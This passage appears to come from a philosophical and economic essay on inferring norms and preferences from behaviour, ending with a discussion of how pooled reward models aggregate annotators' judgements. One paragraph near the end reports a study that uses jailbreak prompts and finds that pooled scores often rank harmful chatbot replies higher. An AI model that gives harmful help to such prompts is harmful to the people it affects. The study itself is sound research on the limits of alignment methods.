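Prohibitions are another difficulty, because people who obey them do nothing that an observer could record. If nobody on a street stares at strangers, there may be a norm against staring, or people may just not be interested in strangers. A norm can even shape behaviour when nobody complies with it. Bicchieri's example comes from Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers with norms of sharing food and repaying help. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would later have to repay, and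 they hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone with a claim to a share. If Turnbull's account is right, the norms explain this secrecy, but an observer who counted gifts would have found very few and might have concluded that the Ik had no such norms.

### Attitudes, rules and pressure

In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define a norm as a cluster of normative attitudes, meaning attitudes about what people should or shouldn't do. These attitudes serve to make people accountable to one another. In their account, legal, moral and social norms differ because they consist of different attitudes. Gerald Gaus (2014), in a review of the book, adds that people create norms rather than discover them, so anyone studying norms needs both philosophy and social science.

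This account explains how the taxpayers can hold one another to a rule that most of them break. An observer can learn little about such attitudes from compliance, and may learn more from excuses. A man who explains to his neighbour why he left rental income off his tax return treats the neighbour as entitled to an explanation. But even a complete record of excuses would only be evidence of the norm, because the norm consists in the attitudes behind them.

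The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a related contrast between habits and rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that, for Hart, people who see themselves as bound by a rule treat it as a reason to obey it or to apply sanctions. He called this the *internal aspect* of rules, and the outlook of someone who uses a rule this way the *internal point of view*. Habits have no internal aspect, so an observer can describe them completely from outside.

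An observer who knows nothing about traffic rules could watch a junction and learn to predict very accurately that cars will stop at a red light, just as people predict rain from dark clouds. But a driver who accepts the rule treats the red light as a reason to stop, and as grounds for criticising anyone who drives through it.

People can accept a rule in Hart's sense without liking it. He allowed that they may accept rules out of long-term self-interest, or because they wish to do as others do. A driver can think a traffic light is pointless and still regard himself as bound by it. People can also say "I had to" without accepting a rule. The permit applicant may say that he had to pay the clerk and mean only that he would not have got a permit otherwise. Hart would say that he was obliged to pay but had no obligation to pay.

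An observer can describe the internal point of view without sharing it. She can report that drivers here treat red lights as a reason to stop, whether or not she thinks they are right to. Her report is still descriptive, but she has to know how drivers think about red lights, as well as when they brake, to make it.

Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, define *normative regularities* as patterns of conformity that social pressure or sanctions help to maintain. Their definition doesn't require a particular mental state, because researchers who do require one can't agree on which. Some say that people must represent an explicit rule, and others look for an intrinsic motive to conform or a characteristic feeling. This disagreement has stalled the debate over whether animals have norms. For example, chimpanzees sometimes intervene to prevent infanticide,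 but even if an experiment proved that they were following a rule, a researcher who thinks norms depend on feelings could still doubt that they had a norm.

Observers can establish more under this definition than under the others, because they can see both conformity and scolding. But the definition also includes a causal claim, that pressure maintains the pattern. If so, the pattern should weaken when the pressure stops, and an observer who has only seen the two together has to assume that it would. Where everybody obeys, she may see no pressure at all, because nobody has given anyone a reason to apply it.

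### Paying people to match each other

A researcher who can't infer a norm from behaviour can ask people about it. But if she asks what they think is appropriate, she collects personal opinions, and on most accounts a social norm is something that members of a community recognise jointly. Krupka and Weber designed a method to elicit this joint judgement. Raters read about a situation and the actions open to someone in it. They rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate, and can earn a bonus by giving the same rating as most of the others. A rater who sees nothing wrong with an action therefore has an incentive to rate it inappropriate if she expects most others to do so.

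Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people from three American universities. At the end of each session they picked one of the rated actions at random and paid an extra $5 or $10, depending on the site, to each rater who had given it the most common rating. The situations were versions of the *dictator game*, in which one person decides how to divide money with an anonymous stranger. In the standard version the decider starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing, and the decider can give away as many dollars as she likes. In the "bully" version each starts with $5, and the decider can give or take up to $5. She can reach exactly the same divisions in both. Each rater saw only one of these two versions. Krupka and Weber then scored the ratings from −1, for very inappropriate, to 1, for very appropriate. Some of the averages were:

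| Final amounts (decider, stranger) | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | Give $0: −0.80 | Take $5: −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | Give $2: −0.44 | Take $3: −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | Give $4: 0.14 | Take $1: −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | Give $5: 0.87 | Leave things as they are: 0.93 |
| $0, $10 | Give $10: 0.18 | Give $5: 0.04 |

When the decider ended up with more than half, raters judged taking more harshly than giving, even though the final amounts were the same. In another version, which Krupka and Weber borrowed from an earlier experiment, the decider could leave with $10 without the stranger learning that there had been money to share. Raters judged this more leniently still, scoring it at −0.07, compared with −0.82 for playing the game and keeping everything.

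The averages conceal some disagreement. Forty-three per cent of raters called giving everything away very appropriate and 26 per cent called it very inappropriate, but its average score of 0.18 looks like mild approval.

Krupka and Weber then gave the choice, with real money, to 106 other students who knew nothing about the ratings. They assumed that the utility *u* of an action *a* to a decider depends on the money she ends up with, *π(a)*, and on the action's average rating, *N(a)*:

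$$u(a) = \beta \, \pi(a) + \gamma \, N(a)$$

The weights β and γ measure how much she cares about each. Because raters judged taking more harshly, Krupka and Weber predicted that more people would split the money equally in the bully version, and that those who didn't would be more likely to take everything. Both predictions held. Leaving aside the few who gave away more than half, 37 per cent split equally in the bully version and 17 per cent in the standard one. Of those who kept more than half, 52 per cent took everything in the bully version, while 40 per cent kept everything in the standard one. From all the choices, they estimated that deciders would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate rather than something very inappropriate.

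Here too, approval of an action did not match how often people chose it. In the standard version, 83 per cent of raters called an equal split very appropriate, but only 8 of the 52 deciders chose it, and 16 kept everything. Raters condemned keeping everything more than any other action, which nobody could have worked out from the deciders' choices alone.

Other researchers measure personal opinion as well. Charness and colleagues describe a two-step method that Bicchieri and Erte Xiao introduced in 2009. Bicchieri and Xiao first asked people whether the decider should split the money roughly equally, then paid them for correctly guessing how many others had said yes. The first answer is a person's own opinion and the second is their expectation about other people's opinions, so a researcher can see how far the two differ. The matching game can't show this difference because raters never give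 their own opinion.

Another obvious weakness of the matching game is that raters earn the bonus for agreeing, whatever their reason. If one rating stood out for some irrelevant reason, they could all choose it, and the researcher would record a norm that didn't exist. Krupka and Weber left a neutral option off their scale because they thought raters might settle on it for convenience. Francesco Fallucchi and Daniele Nosenzo later tried to sway raters by attaching smiling and frowning faces to the ratings. According to Charness and colleagues, the faces made little difference where the norm was clear and had some effect where it was unclear, but Fallucchi and Nosenzo couldn't reproduce that effect in a second study. Other researchers mentioned a relevant law, or told raters what other people were doing, and found no distortion. Several also got much the same ratings without paying for matches,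 so it seems unlikely that raters are just choosing whichever answer will earn the bonus.

These results are encouraging, but most of the tests used dictator games, where people already have strong, familiar norms. Charness and colleagues warn that the method works less well where there is no norm or more than one. If two actions both get high ratings, the community may have a single norm that permits either, or it may contain two groups that disagree.

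The researcher also has to decide whose norm she is measuring. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, varied the group whose ratings participants had to match for two customs that differ between countries, tipping and punctuality. In studies that Charness and colleagues review, people with different social identities, such as Republicans and Democrats, drew on their own group's views only when the experimenters had made that identity salient. A rater's stake in the outcome seems to matter less. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, collected ratings from deciders, recipients and people with nothing to gain, and found similar norms in all three groups.

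Even a perfect match shows only that raters know what their group treats as appropriate. They could all know this while each privately thinks the rule is silly.

### Custom in international law

International lawyers need to distinguish a habit from an accepted rule because a custom among states can become binding law without a treaty. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, set out a test for this in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The test has two elements. The first is a general practice, which must be widespread, representative and consistent but needn't have lasted for any particular time. The second is acceptance of that practice as law, called *opinio juris*, which means that states follow the practice with a sense of legal right or obligation.

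A practice doesn't become law through repetition alone. States lay out red carpets for visiting heads of state as a courtesy, not because they think the law requires it. The Commission calls this kind of practice "mere usage or habit". If states believe something is the law but don't act on it, their belief is only an aspiration.

Lawyers must also establish separately what a state did and whether it thought the law required or allowed this, though they can use a national court's judgment as evidence for both. In the *Asylum* case, Colombia had sheltered a Peruvian politician in its embassy and claimed a customary right to decide for itself that his offence was political. The International Court of Justice found no such custom. States had been inconsistent about asylum, and those that respected it might have done so out of convenience or political expediency.

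A state's reasons matter in other cases too. Doing something because a treaty requires it isn't evidence that a state accepts a custom, but a state that follows the treaty without having joined it may well be showing acceptance. Practice that heavily burdens a state is better evidence than practice that suits it. Even a breach can support a rule, because a government that breaks the rule and then claims an exception is treating it as binding, just as a taxpayer who makes excuses is.

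The test raises a puzzle about how any custom begins, because the first states to follow one can hardly believe that it is already law. The Commission largely avoids this puzzle by addressing how to identify customs and not how they form. Lawyers also have evidence that a visitor to a cafeteria lacks, since governments publish legal opinions, argue in court and send each other formal protests, whereas diners rarely write down why they returned their trays.

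The Commission's treatment of silence is easier to apply elsewhere. A state's failure to object can be evidence that it accepts a practice as lawful, but only if the state knew about the practice and had the time and ability to respond. The practice must also be one the state would be expected to challenge, for example because it harmed the state's interests.

When a community seems to tolerate something, it helps to ask whether its members could object and whether they knew about it. Neighbours who will soon need permits themselves can't easily object to bribes. If forum moderators read a complaint about a post and leave it up, they probably tolerate it, but if nobody reported the post and it arrived among thousands of others, they may never have seen it.

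## Why is a community regularity a narrower target than individual utilities?

A community regularity seems a narrower target than individual utilities because an observer can measure it without asking what each person wants. To learn how many diners in a cafeteria return their trays, for example, she can stand by the rack and count. Learning whether a forum tolerates a post takes more than counting, because she has to find out whether its members saw the post and could have objected. "Narrower" might mean that she needs fewer assumptions, needs less data about each person, or can draw fewer conclusions, and these don't always go together.

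### Two cafeterias with the same count

Suppose that three things decide whether a diner returns her tray: how much she likes doing it for its own sake (*ℓ*, which is negative if she dislikes it), how much pressure she feels from other people (*n*), and chance factors such as a phone call or an armful of books (*ε*). Diner *i* returns her tray if

$$\ell_i + n_i + \varepsilon_i > 0$$

The observer can't see any of these quantities. She sees only the share of diners whose total comes out above zero.

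Now compare two cafeterias with 100 diners each. In the tidy cafeteria, 80 diners like returning their trays and nobody feels any pressure. In the scolding cafeteria only 20 like it, but the regulars glare at anyone who leaves a tray behind, and this moves three quarters of the other 80. Here is how the sums might go, with chance factors too small to change anyone's decision:

| Cafeteria | Number of diners | Liking | Pressure | Total | Returns tray? |
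|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 80 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Tidy | 20 | −1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Scolding | 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Scolding | 60 | −1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Scolding | 20 | −1 | 0 | −1 | No |

In both cafeterias 80% of diners return their trays, and plenty of other mixtures would give the same figure. If *L* is the share of diners who like returning trays, and *q* is the share of the rest whom pressure moves, then the share who return them is

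$$S = L + (1 - L)\,q$$

When *S* is 80%, half the diners might like the job while pressure moves 60% of the others, or nobody might like it while pressure moves 80%. The count is consistent with any value of *L* from 0 to 80%. The upper limit holds only if pressure never keeps a willing diner away from the rack, as it might if her friends thought clearing up was beneath them.

### Fewer assumptions

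To count how many diners return their trays, the observer needs a fair sample and a decision about who counts as a diner. To report how many like returning them, she must also assume how much pressure there is to do so and whose behaviour it changes, and this extra assumption is the hardest to check. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) describes the general dilemma as a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", by which stronger assumptions give more powerful but less credible conclusions from the same data.

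An observer interested in a single diner doesn't have to decide who belongs to the community. A friend who has heard her complain about clearing tables can be fairly sure that she dislikes it, whether or not tourists count as members of the cafeteria. Inferring one person's goals from her behaviour is still difficult, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. A claim about a group therefore doesn't always need fewer assumptions than a claim about an individual, but estimating the share of diners who return trays does need fewer than estimating the share who like returning them.

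Choosing a question because it is easy to answer is also risky. Manski accuses many economists of doing this. They want to know a policy's effect on a whole population but can't estimate it credibly, so they estimate its effect on the people whose treatment changes because of some outside factor, such as a lottery. He compares them to the drunk who looks for his key under a lamppost because the light is better there, and cites the statistician John Tukey's view that it is "far better" to have "an approximate answer to the right question" than an exact answer to the wrong one.

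Whether this criticism applies to the person counting trays depends on what she wants to know. If she is a stranger wondering what people do here, the count is the right evidence. If she is the owner and wonders whether her customers would rather have staff clear the tables, she needs to know what they like, and the count is easy to get but doesn't settle that. Manski would advise her to keep her question and accept a range as the answer, which here is that between none and 80% of her customers like returning trays. That range isn't much help, but she will at least know that she has to ask them.

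### One lunch per diner

The observer can estimate the share accurately even if she sees each diner only once. If she watches *N* independent diners and a share *p* of them return their trays, the usual 95% margin of sampling error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 400 diners and a share of 80%, the margin of error is 3.9 percentage points, so she can report that about 76% to 84% of diners return their trays. Dominitz and Manski (2024) explain in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that pollsters usually set *p* to one half, which gives the largest margin. Here that would be 4.9 points.

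This margin assumes that the decisions are independent. If the 400 diners come in groups of four and everyone in a group copies the first to stand up, the observer has seen only 100 independent decisions, and her margin doubles to 7.8 points. If she watches the same 20 people for 20 days and each always does the same thing, she has seen only 20 independent decisions, and the margin is about 18 points.

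The observer learns very little about an individual diner from watching her at one lunch. Everyone who returns a tray in the tidy cafeteria likes doing it, but in the scolding cafeteria only 20 of the 80 who return one do. She can't even infer how often the diner returns a tray, because a share of 80% could also come from a cafeteria where all the diners are alike, each mildly willing to return a tray but prevented by some accident on one day in five.

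The observer could tell this cafeteria from the tidy one by watching everyone on two days. In the tidy cafeteria, everyone would do the same thing both days. In this one, where all the diners are alike, about 32% would return their tray on one day and leave it on the other. But estimating one diner's own rate to within four points would take about 400 independent lunches, or more than a year and a half of working days, and her rate might change in that time if she hurt her knee or changed jobs.

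So learning the community regularity requires less data about each person than learning individual utilities, although this matters less to a company that already has years of clicks from every user.

Gerard and Volkova measured how much data their method needs to learn a community's regularities. The method scores a reply by how closely it resembles other replies in the community, and they tested whether it gave the higher score to whichever of two replies members had upvoted more. In seven Reddit communities, the method reached 95% of its best accuracy with between 50 pairs of replies (for a human resources forum) and 1,450 (for a history forum). These are small numbers, and none of the data identified who had voted for what.

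But they are small partly because the best accuracy was modest, ranging from 57% to 72%, when a coin toss would be right half the time. In the cookery forum r/askculinary, the best accuracy was 57%, so a coin toss already achieves 88% of it. Reaching 95% of the best accuracy there means being right about 54% of the time, which the method managed after 250 pairs.

### Types of people and particular people

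Economists often work with aggregate data that doesn't identify individuals, such as a supermarket's monthly sales. The political scientist Keith Dowding (2002) argues in *Revealed Preference and External Reference* that the preferences revealed by such data belong to types of people, not to particular people, whom philosophers call *tokens* of the type. If a supermarket raises the price of coffee by 10% and sells 5% less of it, an economist can say that coffee buyers are willing to give up a little coffee to save money. She doesn't have to assume that any customer cut back by 5%, because one regular in 20 may have given up coffee while the rest bought as much as before.

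Dowding's argument seems right about sales figures, and it makes some of the objections to revealed preference less worrying. If one customer stopped buying coffee because her doctor told her to, she isn't a counterexample to a claim about coffee buyers in general. But the argument depends on what data the economist has, so it doesn't show that choices can never reveal a particular person's preferences.

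In *How different are we?*, Surana (2025) starts with individuals and then groups them into types. She uses the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey of the same families, to measure how far apart people's preference rankings are. Her measure, the Kemeny distance, is essentially the number of pairs of options that two people rank in opposite orders. People's choices leave some of their rankings open, so she can only put bounds on the distance, but these are enough to group people with similar preferences. She reports that such groups can substantially strengthen empirical analysis. Here the claims about types rest on claims about individual preferences, so an economist can't make the first and remain neutral about the second.

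It is also unclear how much the word "preference" adds when it applies to a type. Someone could truthfully say that the typical diner in the scolding cafeteria prefers to return her tray, since most diners do return theirs, although 80 in every 100 dislike it. A type has no likings and can't be better or worse off. The economist with the coffee figures has a bit more than a single share to work with, because she can use sales at many prices to predict sales at a new one. But this is still a regularity in what a group does, and an observer who aims for community regularities could accept everything Dowding says about it.

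### Members who leave no trace

Even the share can be hard to establish when some members do nothing that an observer can record. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, of whom 100 vote on a post and 70 of those approve. A moderator who knows nothing about the other 900 can't conclude that 70% of members approve. The share could be anywhere from 7% (70 members), if the other 900 all disapprove, to 97% (970 members), if they all approve.

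Dominitz and Manski set out this reasoning for election polls. Write *y* = 1 for a member who approves and *z* = 1 for a member who votes. Then

$$P(y{=}1) = P(y{=}1 \mid z{=}1)\,P(z{=}1) + P(y{=}1 \mid z{=}0)\,P(z{=}0)$$

The moderator knows that 10% of members vote and that 70% of those voters approve. She doesn't know *P(y=1 | z=0)*, the share of non-voters who approve, and without further assumptions it could be anything from 0 to 1. The range for approval among all members is therefore as wide as the share who didn't vote, here 90 percentage points. It would be equally wide in a forum with a million members and the same voting rate.

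They apply this to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 registered voters and got answers from 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, with an ordinary margin of sampling error of 2.5 points. Dominitz and Manski calculate that a pollster who assumed nothing about the people who didn't respond should report 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. (Their margin is the root-mean-square error in the worst case, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 2.5.)

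Assumptions narrow the range quickly. If the pollster thinks that people who didn't respond were less likely to support Trump than those who did, by at most 10 points, the estimate becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1. The forum moderator could reason in the same way:

| What she assumes about members who didn't vote | Approval among all members |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% to 97% |
| Between 30% and 70% of them approve | 34% to 70% |
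| Their approval is within 10 points of the voters' | 61% to 79% |
| They approve at the same rate as the voters | 70% |

Horowitz and Manski (1995) had already made the point behind the last row. Except in special cases, an analyst with missing responses can get a single figure only by making assumptions she can't test, though she can find bounds without them. Pollsters often weight their respondents so that each age group, for example, counts in proportion to its size in the population. But this corrects the estimate only if people who answer are like people of the same age who don't.

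The full range from 7% to 97% is probably too wide for most forums, because it would be strange if all 900 silent people disliked a post that most voters liked. But the moderator's reasons for thinking so come from her knowledge of forums, not from the votes. She could report only that 70% of voters approve, which needs no assumption about anyone else, though that would describe only a tenth of the forum.

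If she wanted to know what all the members actually prefer, she would still be missing the same votes, and she would also have to work out why people cast the votes she does have, since they may vote to please their friends. The missing votes therefore don't make individual preferences easier to infer than approval.

Gerard and Volkova see this gap as an ethical problem as well as a statistical one. Marginalised members, people who read without posting, and people who have left contribute nothing to the traces of acceptance that the researchers' method uses, but a model trained on those traces still affects them.

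People who have left also complicate the question of who is a member. Suppose 600 of a forum's 1,000 members approve of jokes about newcomers, and 300 of the 400 who don't approve get tired of the jokes and leave. An observer who correctly counts the views of every remaining member will now find 86% approval (600 of 700) instead of 60%, although nobody has changed their mind.

### Which people, and on which occasions?

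A community can also be too large a unit. Imagine a cycling forum where half the members race and half ride to work. Among the racers, 95% approve of posts about the fastest way through a red light, compared with 5% of the commuters. Overall approval is 50%, but nearly everyone has a clear view, and a newcomer could predict most people's view by asking what kind of cycling they do. If she saw only the overall figure, she might think that members were undecided or that they disagreed at random.

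The observer can avoid this if she knows to split the forum, but the votes aren't labelled with the right groups. If she divides the members by age and both halves contain the same mixture of racers and commuters, she will find 50% in each group and may conclude that the forum isn't divided. She also can't keep splitting until every group is unanimous, because a group of one always is, and she would be back to inferring individual preferences from very little data.

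Averaging over occasions raises the same difficulty. If three quarters of the cafeteria's meals are lunches, the overall 80% could come from 95% of diners returning their trays at lunch and 35% at dinner. A stranger who relies on the overall figure at dinner will misjudge the custom.

Gerard and Volkova tested how much context matters by comparing two versions of their score. One compared a reply with about 1,000 replies picked at random from the whole community. The other used only replies from the 150 most similar conversations. The results for four of the seven forums show how much the difference varied:

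| Forum | Accuracy using the whole community | Accuracy using similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources (r/askhr) | 68% | 71% |
| Cookery (r/askculinary) | 51% | 57% |
| History (r/askhistorians) | 60% | 72% |
| Science fiction (r/asksciencefiction) | 49% | 65% |

On the science-fiction forum, the version that ignored context did no better than guessing. This is good evidence that a single description of what a community accepts can leave out most of what an observer needs. Including context helped much less on the human-resources forum, perhaps because people there ask for similar kinds of advice. Some estimates are rough, particularly for the history forum, which had only 164 test pairs.

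Gerard and Volkova also report that accuracy falls when the neighbourhood of conversations is either too broad or too narrow. To help choose its size, they used votes to check whether a given size worked. An observer in a community without such votes would have to use a size from elsewhere and assume that it suits her case.

### When conditions change

An observer who knows only that 80% of diners return their trays can tell a newcomer what to expect and the owner how big a rack to buy. She can't say whether the diners would vote to keep the rack or would miss the glaring if it stopped. But knowing the diners' preferences wouldn't be enough to draw all of her conclusions either. In the scolding cafeteria, someone who knew exactly what everybody liked, but nothing about the pressure, would predict that 20% of diners return their trays, which is 60 points below the rate she observed.

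To recover the share from facts about individuals, he would also need to know about pressure and chance. With all of that, he could predict the share in conditions nobody has observed, which she can't do. This is the most serious objection to settling for a regularity, and economists call it the *Lucas critique*.

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) argues that people's decisions depend on the policies they live under, so a change of policy can alter the relationships that economists estimated under the old one. The standard example is inflation. For years, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, but this relationship depended on what people expected. A government could not keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation, because once people came to expect it, they built it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappeared.

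Suppose the owners of both cafeterias put up a notice asking customers not to glare at each other, and the customers obey. In the tidy cafeteria, 80% of diners still return their trays. In the scolding cafeteria, the 60% of diners who had returned theirs under pressure stop, and the share falls to 20%. An observer who had only counted trays would have forecast 80% for both. She didn't have to assume anything about why people return their trays, but her forecast holds only as long as those reasons stay the same.

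Modelling individuals doesn't automatically solve this. If an analyst gives each of the 100 customers in the scolding cafeteria her own utility function, but takes every returned tray as proof that the diner likes returning trays, he will still forecast 80% after the notice goes up, making the same mistake as the observer. To forecast correctly, he has to separate liking from pressure, which requires the assumption the observer was trying to avoid.

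People's preferences can also change. Some of the diners who returned their trays under pressure may have got used to a clean table and will keep returning them after the pressure stops. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a blog post, applies the critique to the school of economists that Lucas helped to found. They had responded to it by building models of the whole economy from individuals who plan ahead and choose the best option, but they had to simplify drastically to get numerical results. The post recommends scepticism toward the predictions of any econometric model whose parameters may be unstable. That is sensible, but it doesn't make the two approaches equally useful. The model of individuals could at least predict the fall to 20% if someone found out how much pressure there was, whereas someone who knew only the share of diners returning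 their trays couldn't use that information.

In one situation, however, the count has an advantage even over complete knowledge of the individuals. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, studied models in which people want to do what others do. When this wish is strong enough, the same people can settle into more than one average pattern of behaviour, each of which confirms what everyone expected. The scolding cafeteria could work like this. Suppose that the 60 movable diners return their trays only if they expect at least half of all diners to do so:

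- If they expect 80 diners to return their trays, all 60 join the 20 who like doing it, and 80 do.
- If they expect only 20, none of the 60 bother, and 20 do.

Each person has the same likes and the same sensitivity to other people in both cases. Someone who knew all this couldn't work out which custom the cafeteria has, but a visitor could find out in one lunch hour. The visitor wouldn't learn how easily the custom could change, though. If the rack broke and diners got used to seeing trays on tables, the share who return them could fall to 20% and stay there after the repair.

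Gerard and Volkova recommend their method only for stable communities with established norms, and say that explicit human supervision remains necessary where a community is small, polarised or changing quickly. This advice is reasonable and excludes many cases in which a learned regularity would soon be out of date. But a pattern can be stable for years because the pressure behind it has been constant, as in the scolding cafeteria, which would have looked like a stable community with an established norm until the notice went up.

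## Does a model fitted to many people's judgements describe anyone's utility?

Economists who study a whole economy often treat its shoppers as one person, the *representative consumer*, whose purchases equal everybody's purchases added together. They give her a utility function and work out how she would respond to a tax or a price rise. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) objects that total purchases needn't look like one person's choices, and that even when they do, the representative consumer's preferences may be the opposite of the real shoppers'.

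### The representative consumer

Suppose Ann sells cakes and Ben sells coffee, so each earns more when the price of their own product goes up. Over two weeks they buy the following:

| | Week 1 (coffee 2, cake 1) | Week 2 (coffee 1, cake 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 coffees and 1 cake, for 5 | 1 coffee and 4 cakes, for 9 |
| Ben | 4 coffees and 1 cake, for 9 | 1 coffee and 2 cakes, for 5 |
| Together | 6 coffees and 2 cakes, for 14 | 2 coffees and 6 cakes, for 14 |

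Ann and Ben are both consistent. Ann couldn't have afforded her second basket in week 1, when it would have cost 6, and Ben couldn't have afforded his first basket in week 2. But together they spent 14 each week, when the other week's combined basket would have cost only 10. If we treat them as a single shopper, that shopper violates the weak axiom of revealed preference.

Kirman reports a series of proofs, starting with Hugo Sonnenschein's in 1972 and Gérard Debreu's in 1974, that this problem is general. Even if every shopper maximises utility as textbooks assume, total demand is guaranteed to have only three properties: it changes continuously with prices, it satisfies the overall budget constraint, and it depends only on relative prices. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed that the problem can persist even when everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income. Jackson and Yariv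 find in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a representative who shares the structure of the population's preferences exists only under strong restrictions on individual utility functions.

In an example that Michael Jerison published in 1984, two people with fairly ordinary tastes each receive a fixed share of total income, and their combined purchases are exactly those that a single "representative consumer" would make. This representative consumer prefers situation *a* to situation *b*, but both people prefer *b* to *a*. An economist who judged policies by the representative consumer's utility could therefore recommend a change that left everybody worse off.

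This can't happen when the representative chooses directly between two situations. If two people in situation *a* could together have afforded everything they buy in *b*, at least one of them could have afforded their own share of it and chose something else. But the representative may also rank two situations indirectly, by comparing each with a third. Suppose Ann ranks three situations *b*, *a*, *c*, from best to worst, and Ben ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. The representative may rank *a* above *c* because of what Ann gains, and *c* above *b* because of what Ben gains. To be consistent, she must then rank *a* above *b*, though Ann and Ben both prefer *b*.

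In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described a related problem in voting. If one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no ranking of the candidates agrees with every majority.

A total can also be more regular than the individual behaviour it sums. Kirman cites Werner Hildenbrand's 1983 proof that, with a certain distribution of incomes, total demand for each good falls when its price rises, even though a given shopper's demand may not. Real incomes don't have quite that distribution, but the proof shows that an economist can have good reason to expect total demand to follow a pattern without attributing a utility function to anyone.

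### One score for everybody

A reward model trained on many annotators' answers closely resembles the representative consumer. Developers usually fit one score to all the comparisons, as if a single person had made them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user".

The usual formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives the probability that someone with utilities *u* picks reply *x* over reply *y* as

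$$\sigma\big(u(x)-u(y)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

If she values the replies equally, she picks each half the time. If she values *x* more by 1, she picks it 73% of the time, and if by 3, about 95%.

Suppose that 60% of annotators value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10, and everyone always picks the reply they value more. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted score puts A above B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a developer who trains a language model to score highly will get A. But average utility is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. The 0.41 difference doesn't describe any annotator either, since the true difference is 1 for most of them and −10 for the rest.

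More comparisons wouldn't help the developer tell which option has the higher average utility. If the minority valued B at 0.1 instead of 10, B's average utility would fall to 0.04, well below A's, but the annotators would give exactly the same answers.

This kind of average also requires more than the definition of utility used so far, in which the numbers give only the order of one person's preferences. To say that B is better on average, we have to assume that the numbers measure the strength of preferences and that a 10 for one annotator means ten times as much as a 1 for another. Someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to prefer the average to the majority's choice, but also can't call the pooled score a measure of anyone's utility.

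### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree about more than two replies, a pooled model ranks the replies by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point each time a voter places her above a rival. This gives the same order as ranking candidates by the average share of head-to-head comparisons they win.

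The proof assumes a finite set of options, unlimited comparisons, and pairs drawn so that each is equally likely to come up. It also assumes that the developer can choose any scores at all, whereas a real reward model has to compute them with a neural network. The people making the comparisons may differ in ways that the model has no record of, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call *hidden context*. Write *p(a, c)* for the share of comparisons in which people pick *a* over *c*, and *û* for the fitted score. At the best fit, a small change in any score no longer improves the predictions, which requires for every option *a* that

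$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The left side adds up the shares of comparisons that the model predicts *a* will win, and the right side adds up the shares it did win. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted total, because its score exceeds each rival's by more. Since the two sides are equal, it must also have a higher actual total. The order of the scores is therefore the order of the Borda counts. (Developers often add a small penalty on large scores. This leaves the argument intact, because the penalty adds a term to the left side that also rises with the score.)

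Ranking by Borda count can go against both the majority and the average. Here is an example that Siththaranjan and colleagues use in a proof, with dishes in place of letters:

| Dish | Value to 60% of diners | Value to the next 30% | Value to the last 10% | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Soup | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| Sandwich | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

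A majority prefers curry to soup and to the sandwich, and curry has by far the highest average utility. Yet a pooled model ranks soup first, because such a large majority prefers soup to the sandwich. If the cafeteria stopped serving sandwiches and the developer collected new comparisons, the model would rank curry first, though no diner had changed her mind about curry or soup.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and that distribution isn't too unusual. So a pooled model may do well on spelling or clarity, where annotators probably differ by about as much over one reply as over another. It does badly when a few people care intensely about something that hardly affects the rest. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot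 trained on feedback from mostly wealthy students. It learns to leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, because most users would rather read something else.

They tested a case of hidden context using a set of chatbot replies in which some labels marked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They then used the fitted scores to compare pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A score fitted to the helpfulness labels ranked the harmful reply higher for 52% of the prompts, and one fitted to the harmlessness labels did so for 4%. A score fitted to both did so for 25%, which fits neither standard.

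*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. This seems right, and it means that a developer who trains a model on people's preferences has adopted a voting rule, even without knowing any voting theory.

### How far from the average?

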